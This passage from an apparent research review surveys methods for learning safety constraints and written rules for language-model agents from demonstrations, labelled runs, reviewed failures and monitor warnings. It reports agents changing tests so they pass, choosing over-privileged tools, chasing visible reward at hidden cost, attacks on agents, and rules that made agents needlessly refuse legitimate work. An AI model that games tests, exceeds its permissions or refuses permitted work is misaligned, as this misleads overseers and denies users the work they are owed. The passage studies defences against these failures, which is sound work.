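|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, learned constraint | 0.205 | 0.833 | 0.231 | 1.523 |
| Table, no constraint | 0.161 | 1.757 | 0.189 | 2.588 |
| Table, hand-coded constraint | 0.214 | 1.102 | 0.212 | 1.860 |
| DistilBERT, learned constraint | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| DistilBERT, no constraint | 0.296 | 1.341 | 0.289 | 2.177 |
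| DistilBERT, hand-coded constraint | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.900 | 0.036 |

In the table-based version, the learned constraint reduced violations by 53 percent before the change and 41 percent after it. It did better than the hand-coded constraint, but results varied so much between trials that the difference could easily be due to chance. All three table-based agents succeeded in less than a quarter of their runs, so the policy training was poor.

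DistilBERT had no violations, but it failed in 80 percent of runs. Since it never entered a danger zone, it must have failed by not reaching the goal in time. An agent that never left the first room would also have had no violations. The success rate had a standard deviation of 0.4, which is what ten trials would give if two policies always succeeded and eight never did. The same model succeeded 90 percent of the time with the hand-coded constraint, so it could do the task. The learned constraint was probably too strict, or training under it went wrong.

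The grid also let an agent stay safe without giving up any reward. Of the 70 shortest routes from start to goal, 34 avoid the first danger zone and 18 avoid both. The experiment therefore didn't test whether safety constraints can be inferred from rewards that demonstrators pass up. The new danger zone didn't test transfer either, because the researchers supplied new demonstrations that took it into account and continued training.

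The experiment therefore shows that an algorithm can learn which moves are dangerous from labelled examples written as text, and relearn them when the dangers change. It provides very little evidence about current agents. With 25 rooms and four moves, demonstrations can cover nearly every move in every room, but they can't cover nearly every command on a command line. DistilBERT is also a small model built to represent text, not to plan and call tools. A grid of numbered rooms can't test whether a current model, already trained on text about things like the purpose of backups, would need far fewer demonstrations or would keep acting on that training when the demonstrations contradict it.

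### Rewards written as code

Better evidence that language models can generalise from a few demonstrations comes from work on rewards rather than safety costs. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, uses a language model to write a reward function as a Python program. The model proposes several programs based on expert trajectories, then repeatedly revises them using examples they scored wrongly. The search keeps the programs that best separate expert states from others. In some experiments, an agent also trains with the best program as its reward function, and its attempts become new negative examples.

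The phone experiments used recordings of people operating the Clock app on Android. Twelve showed them setting a timer, eight running a stopwatch and eight pausing one. About 800 recordings from other apps, such as Calculator, served as negative examples. The resulting program scored every expert state above every negative one. This was a fairly easy test, since a program could do well just by recognising the Clock app.

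The GRACE paper then used learned rewards to train a three-billion-parameter model on three clock tasks in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone environment. It reports a training curve averaged over the three tasks, so good performance on two could hide a failure on the third. On a set of simple grid tasks, one shared GRACE reward led to 92 percent success, compared with 95 percent for the true reward and 31 percent for an imitation method. GRACE had 8 demonstrations per task, while the imitation method had 2,000.

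GRACE infers rewards, not constraints. The published timer program gives 0.2 points for opening the timer tab, more for each correct leading digit, and 100 for the exact time, whether or not the timer is running. An engineer can read the program and see exactly what it rewards, and also that it prohibits nothing. An agent that deleted all the user's alarms while setting the timer would still get the full reward.

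The programs also sometimes get the demonstrated task wrong. When the agent had to open two doors in order, GRACE often failed to capture the order. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant negative trajectory easily fixes such mistakes. For a safety rule, someone would have to record or simulate the violation to provide that trajectory. A natural next experiment would keep the task reward fixed and have the model write the cost function instead. This would resemble existing work on extracting written rules from agents' records.

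### No newer direct test

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no newer direct test of inverse constraint learning on a language-model agent. Zhang and colleagues published a method in October, but it is for simulated robots.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) is the nearest related work on larger language models. It builds on CoCoRL, the method that permits only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour. CoCoRL computes the safe region far too slowly to handle the thousands of numbers in a model's internal state, so Chen and colleagues train a classifier on text labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier's flat boundaries enclose a safe region, and the method moves the model's internal state back when it leaves that region.

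On three models, the boundaries classified 84 to 91 percent of test examples correctly, and an ordinary small neural network did slightly better. The method made attacks designed to elicit harmful answers succeed less often. But it needs labels for both safe and unsafe text, and it controls only the text a model writes, not the effects of its tool calls on a server. It also doesn't learn from a demonstrator passing up a better option.

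Researchers could now test directly whether a safety cost learned from demonstrations transfers to a new environment. They could write a hidden rule about backups, ask administrators who know the rule to free disk space on a YoloFS server, and infer a safety cost from the resulting file changes. They could then give that cost to an agent working on a server with different folder names and a recycle folder, and count the backups it destroys and the expired duplicates it refuses to delete.

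## Learning written rules from language-model agents' records

A company that records what its agents do can turn the records into readable rules, such as "never delete the last copy of a file". An administrator can check such a rule before it takes effect, which is much harder with a cost function stored in a neural network. In 2026, several groups published methods for deriving such rules. Most of these methods use more information than inverse constraint learning does, because a person or a monitor tells the learner when an agent has done something wrong.

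For the agent that frees disk space, the evidence could take four forms:

| Evidence | What the learner sees | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Safe records only | Agents clear caches and never delete backups | Whether other deletions are forbidden or just never came up |
| Runs labelled safe or unsafe | A run that deleted a backup, labelled unsafe | Which step did the harm, and why |
| Reviewed failures | A note that step 7 destroyed the only copy | Which similar deletions are fine |
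| Bare warnings | A warning at step 7 | What was wrong with step 7 |

### Rules from safe records

In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) use almost the same evidence as inverse constraint learning. They ran a research assistant and an IT support agent on 60 ordinary requests each, recorded the tool calls, and assumed that nothing went wrong during this period. From these records, their system derives the permitted order of tool calls, a range for each number (such as the time of day) and a pattern for each text input (such as a file path). To write the patterns, it groups similar inputs and has a language model merge them into a few general expressions.

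The system doesn't use the task's reward, so it can't distinguish a shortcut that the agent avoided from an action that nobody needed, and it forbids both. In one published example, an agent may read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, although the records contain no evidence that reading a file at 21:00 would do harm. The rule is over-conservative, like a constraint that closes route C.

The rules can also be too loose. The language model wrote a pattern for the file-writing tool that accepted any text when it had 10 recordings, and a much narrower one when it had 60. It had generalised too far from the 10 examples, so extra data made the pattern stricter, which did not happen in Kim and colleagues' maze.

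In a test on 80 ordinary requests and 20 misleading ones, the rules wrongly blocked 8 of the ordinary requests and missed 2 of the misleading ones. Half of the wrongly blocked requests had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the rest led to workflows that differed from the recorded ones. Because the test included only 20 misleading requests, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent.

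### Revising a rule with labelled runs

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a rule written by an expert and corrects it using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Rules combine predicates, which are yes-or-no tests of a single event, such as whether a command is destructive or whether a household robot is near a danger zone. Programmers write 16 to 24 predicates in advance for each kind of agent. An example of a rule is "the command deletes files and the target is not a temporary file". If any rule matches any event in a run, AutoSpec classifies the whole run as unsafe.

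The labels also apply to whole runs, since a person may notice a bad outcome without knowing which step caused it. AutoSpec repeats these steps:

1. Apply the current rules to the labelled runs. Collect the unsafe runs that the rules missed and the safe runs that they flagged.
2. Pass these mistakes to an inductive logic programming solver, which searches for a short logical formula that fits a set of examples. Here it looks for the simplest combination of predicates that holds for every missed unsafe run and for none of the wrongly flagged safe ones.
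3. Use the predicates in the formula to propose edits. An edit can add a condition to a rule, add an exception, drop a condition or create a separate rule.
4. Score each edited set of rules on all the labelled runs. Keep the best set if it improves on the current one, and otherwise stop.

The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe runs that the rules flag). AutoSpec breaks ties by preferring higher precision, then fewer remaining mistakes, then fewer rules.

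Here is an invented example with three labelled runs and an expert rule that flags every deletion.

| Run | Deletes files | Target is in a temporary folder | Target is the last copy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Unsafe |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Safe |
| 3 | No | No | No | Safe |

The rule covers all deletions, so it flags runs 1 and 2. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. Run 2 is a safe counterexample. If AutoSpec uses it to add an exception for temporary folders, the rule flags only run 1 and its F1 rises to 1.

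However, adding the condition "the target is the last copy" would also raise F1 to 1, and the tie-breakers rank the two edits equally. Only the first resulting rule protects an expired duplicate in an ordinary folder, and only the second protects a last copy in a temporary folder. A fourth run with a safe deletion of an expired duplicate from an ordinary folder would rule out the first rule. As with routes A and C, the useful next example is one on which the remaining candidates disagree.

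If nobody had written the "last copy" predicate, AutoSpec couldn't have proposed the second rule, however many labelled runs it had. Ma and colleagues suggest using the mistakes that remain at the end to identify missing predicates. Each rule also applies to only one event at a time. To forbid reading a password file and later sending data elsewhere, someone would have to write a predicate that takes earlier events into account.

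### How well AutoSpec's rules worked

The researchers used 191 runs of agents executing code, 91 of them unsafe, and 100 runs of simulated household robots, 52 of them unsafe. They compared AutoSpec with the expert's original rule, a language model that saw five labelled examples of each kind, a version of AutoSpec without the logic solver, and a random search over edits.

| Method | Code, false alarms | Code, unsafe runs missed | Robots, false alarms | Robots, unsafe runs missed |
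|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's rule | 31 | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| Language model | 0 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| AutoSpec without the solver | 0 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Random search | 32 | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| AutoSpec | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The expert's rule was too broad for code and too narrow for robots, and AutoSpec corrected both errors. But the results of this comparison probably overstate how well AutoSpec does on new runs. Ma and colleagues describe them as results on held-out data, yet the robot results cover all 52 unsafe robot runs in the dataset. AutoSpec's F1 scores in the comparison, 0.980 and 0.933, are also identical to its scores on the runs it learned from.

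A separate test is a better guide to how the rules perform on new runs. AutoSpec learned from 70 percent of the runs, and the researchers applied its rules to the other 30 percent. The F1 score was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. The code rules raised no false alarms and missed about 8 percent of unsafe runs. The robot rules missed about 11 percent of unsafe runs, and 20 percent of their alarms were false.

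Even this test used new runs from the same collections and no new tools. The safe code runs may also have been unusually easy to recognise, because the researchers prompted a language model to write runs that would avoid triggering the security predicates. Most code runs had only one or two events, so they provide little evidence about harm that builds up over a long task.

### Rules from reviewed failures

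When only the whole run is labelled, the learner has to work out what went wrong. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) used records in which a reviewer had already identified the faulty action. They extracted the context, action and consequence from each of 461 coding-agent failures on 282 tasks, then generalised these findings and merged duplicates to produce 15 rules.

Each rule states when it applies, the relevant stage of the work, what not to do, any exception and what to do instead. For example, when a test exposes a bug, the agent must not change the test to make it pass, unless the task asks for a corrected test. It should fix the code and run the test again. The exception serves the same purpose as one in AutoSpec, but it comes from what the task authorises, whereas AutoSpec adds an exception only after a rule has wrongly flagged a safe run.

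The researchers tested the rules on 100 other tasks, each containing a planted problem such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without.

| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
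| Completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Needlessly refused or skipped legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Succeeded in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Chance could explain the drop in completed work but not the rise in needless refusals. The evaluation used new tasks, but only one model and one software repository, and the reviewers could see which runs had used the rules.

A bigger limitation is that Dai and Wang compared the rules only with having no rules. The experiment therefore shows that these 15 rules help, but a programmer might have quickly written equally good ones by hand. The rules are also only instructions in the agent's prompt, so the agent can still break them. On 33 of the 100 tasks, abnormal actions occurred both with and without the rules.

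### When a language model reviews the failures

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) automates the review. The method revises an agent's harness, the software around the model, which includes its instructions, safety rules, stored lessons and tool permissions. In each round, the agent attempts 15 tasks twice under each of six conditions, five of which involve an attack, for a total of 180 runs. GPT-5.5 then diagnoses the failures, attributes them to part of the harness and proposes a small edit. The method keeps the edit only if safety improves and the agent's usefulness doesn't fall. Over 20 rounds, it kept five edits.

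In one failure, the user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app onto their phone. The agent searched for apps, opened the store and tried to install one. The revised harness lets the agent recommend apps and point to the official store but leaves the installation to the user.

The next table gives the results on the 185 held-out tasks, followed by the harm score on AgentHarm, a separate benchmark that the researchers did not use for learning.

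| Measure | No defence | Starting harness | Revised harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 34.6% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Unsafe behaviour without an attack | 42.9% | 25.7% | 19.8% |
| Usefulness under attack | 38.7% | 33.5% | 47.6% |
| Harm score on AgentHarm | 51.9% | 19.8% | 9.8% |

The starting harness accounts for 26 of the 29 percentage points by which successful attacks fell. Learning contributed more to other results. It reversed the loss of usefulness caused by the starting harness, raised usefulness above its original level, and halved the harm score on AgentHarm, the unseen benchmark. GPT-5.5 both proposed the edits and judged the first three measures, so it could have missed the same problems in both roles. A different model judged AgentHarm, which makes that result more convincing.

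Qu and colleagues also tested the revised harness, learned with DeepSeek-V3.2, on three other models. It made all three safer overall than having no defence. This is the best evidence so far that written rules can work on models other than the one that produced the records, though part of the benefit again comes from the starting harness.

### Rules from bare warnings

The learner gets much less information in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026). In its method, EPO-Safe, a language model plans a series of moves, and a monitor marks any dangerous step without giving a reason. After a few attempts, the model reviews the records and writes up to ten rules, which go into its instructions for the next round.

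In one small grid, a box blocks the direct route to the goal, and pushing it down traps it permanently in a corner. The visible reward is 45 for the direct route and 43 for the detour, but a hidden score that counts the damage is only 35 for the direct route. After one round of warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that for the box's square, "entering from the north is dangerous; entering from the west is safe".

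Gallego tested the method on five grids, with nine attempts per run, and on five text scenarios, such as a database migration, with fifteen attempts per run. By the last round on the grids, Claude's median number of warnings was zero on all five, and Gemini 3 Flash's was zero on four. Both models also reached zero warnings in every text scenario. But models that received no warnings didn't always perform well. On one grid, Claude's median hidden score was 25, while the safe route was worth 41.

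A version that reviewed the same kind of records without warnings learned to pursue the visible reward. It kept pushing the box into the corner, and on a racing grid Claude switched from a safe route to an unsafe one. The reward alone gave the model no reason to avoid the damage. EPO-Safe has no demonstrator to show what to avoid, so the agent has to do something dangerous and receive a warning to learn this.

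The warnings don't have to be perfect. When half of the safe steps also triggered warnings, the hidden score fell by 15 percent on average, though it fell by 59 percent on one grid. Gallego didn't test missed warnings but expects them to do more harm than false ones, because the model can't learn about a danger that the monitor never flags.

The experiments also did not test a learned rule on a new map. The rule about the box is correct for its own grid, but on another grid a push from the west could trap the box just as permanently. Another learned rule is to avoid "cell B", which would be as unreliable on a new map as a rule about folders called `backup` would be on a new server. A rule against pushing a box where nobody can retrieve it would transfer better, but the model doesn't have to find that rule when it learns from only one map.

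### What past use says about permissions

Limiting an agent to the tools in its access logs is a simple way to write permissions, but it can remove tools the agent will need later. An agent that has cleared caches for six months may never have needed the tool that restores a backup, so it would not have that tool when a disk first fails.

An agent's past tool use can also include actions it shouldn't have taken. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which models often chose a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after a temporary failure. If an agent once used an administrator's tool because the ordinary one had timed out, permissions based on the log would make that access permanent.

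*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses records for a narrower purpose, to confirm which tools an agent has and what each one does. The system reads the agent's code to list its tools, then prompts the agent to use each one and checks the resulting trace. In tests on 500 agents built from a pool of 20 tools, it found 99.7 percent of the tools and listed none that didn't exist.

AgenTRIM decides separately whether the agent may use a tool. By default, it labels tools that make lasting changes as high-risk and tools that only read as low-risk. The agent can use any low-risk tool. When it proposes using a high-risk tool, a language model must first check the call against a summary of the task so far and approve it. The restore tool would therefore remain available even if nobody had ever used it, and one past use of an administrator's tool wouldn't guarantee another.

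This depends on having the right labels. Reading a password file changes nothing, so it gets a low-risk label by default, however sensitive the password. An organisation can change the labels or add its own rules. In one test with 1,000 requests, the researchers required a safety tool to accompany certain other tools, and AgenTRIM never broke the requirement. But the researchers wrote those rules themselves, so the test shows that AgenTRIM can enforce a policy without showing whether it can infer one from records.

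*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of these architectures should measure wrongly denied requests and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. It makes sense to test learned rules the same way, because researchers testing AgentGuard would have missed its needless refusals if they had counted only abnormal actions.

### The same action under two policies

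The learned rule about installing apps matches the benchmark's definition of safety, but a phone owner who asked for the download might reasonably want the agent to complete the task. The record can't settle whether it should, because that depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains models to judge an agent's record against whatever policy the user supplies. Some training examples keep the same record but change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy, while others keep the same policy but change what the agent did. In one pair, the request, tool call and successful delivery are identical, but the agent breaks one policy and complies with the other. Small differences in wording can also matter, since a failed attempt to delete a file breaks a rule against attempting deletion but not one against completing it.

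Suppose one company must erase customer data, including backups, after 90 days, while another must keep its backups for seven years. The first must delete a 91-day-old backup that the second is forbidden to delete. A rule learned perfectly from the first company's records would be wrong at the second, and more records from the first wouldn't help. Pooling the two companies' records could make things worse, because AutoSpec would receive runs with the same predicates but opposite labels. No rule could fit both unless someone added a predicate for the company.

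AdaGuard avoids this by taking the policy as an input instead of inferring it. The researchers used 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. The largest model, with eight billion parameters, correctly judged whether the agent had broken the policy in 89.5 percent of test cases. It identified exactly which rules the agent had broken, if any, in 77.1 percent. It missed about 18 percent of the violations.

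On DynaBench, another set of user-defined policies, its accuracy was 76.8 percent, compared with 80.1 percent for a specialised model of the same size. Feng and colleagues say this result doesn't establish that the model can transfer to new policies without further training. So a model may misapply an organisation's policy even when it is written down.

### Written rules compared with learned costs

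Written rules have the clearest advantage when someone has to correct them. Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners to compare AutoSpec's rules with a language model's judgments and explanations. The rules scored 4.83 on a five-point scale for how easy they would be to improve, and the language model scored 2.73. But the study didn't test whether the practitioners could spot a faulty rule.

Reading a rule isn't always enough to understand it, so an inspector also needs to try it on examples, as a tester would with a learned cost. Abaev and colleagues published a file-path pattern that they say limits an agent to text files in two folders, but its last alternative matches any text file in any folder, as long as the path contains no spaces. Predicates have a similar weakness, since a predicate such as "temporary file" is only as reliable as the code that checks for it.

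Written rules and learned costs also have different gaps. A rule made of predicates ignores anything the predicates don't measure. A neural network gives every action a cost, but that cost may be nearly meaningless far from the training data. Rules in ordinary language can cover situations that nobody listed, because the agent interprets them, but the agent may misinterpret or ignore the rules. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, treats working out a policy and enforcing it on tool calls as separate problems, and neither a rule nor a cost solves the enforcement problem.

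Most of the rules described here either allow or forbid an action, as hard constraints do, so costs are better when some risk is acceptable.

When the environment changes, an engineer can edit a written rule directly. On the server with the recycle folder, she could replace "do not delete the last copy" with "do not permanently destroy the last copy". Making the same change to a neural network would usually take new data and more training. She still has to notice that deletion now works differently. The experiments tested new runs, new tasks and, in one case, other models, but none isolated a change in how familiar tools respond.

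Inverse constraint learning could also supply the labels that these methods need. If administrators were recorded moving files elsewhere instead of deleting the backups, a learner could construct a run in which they delete the backups, label it unsafe, and give it to AutoSpec with the real runs labelled safe. AutoSpec would then produce a readable rule without anyone having lost a backup. But the unsafe label would rest on assumptions, such as that the administrators could have deleted the backups. If their accounts had no permission to do so, the label would be unfounded, and AutoSpec would still turn it into a rule that looked sensible.
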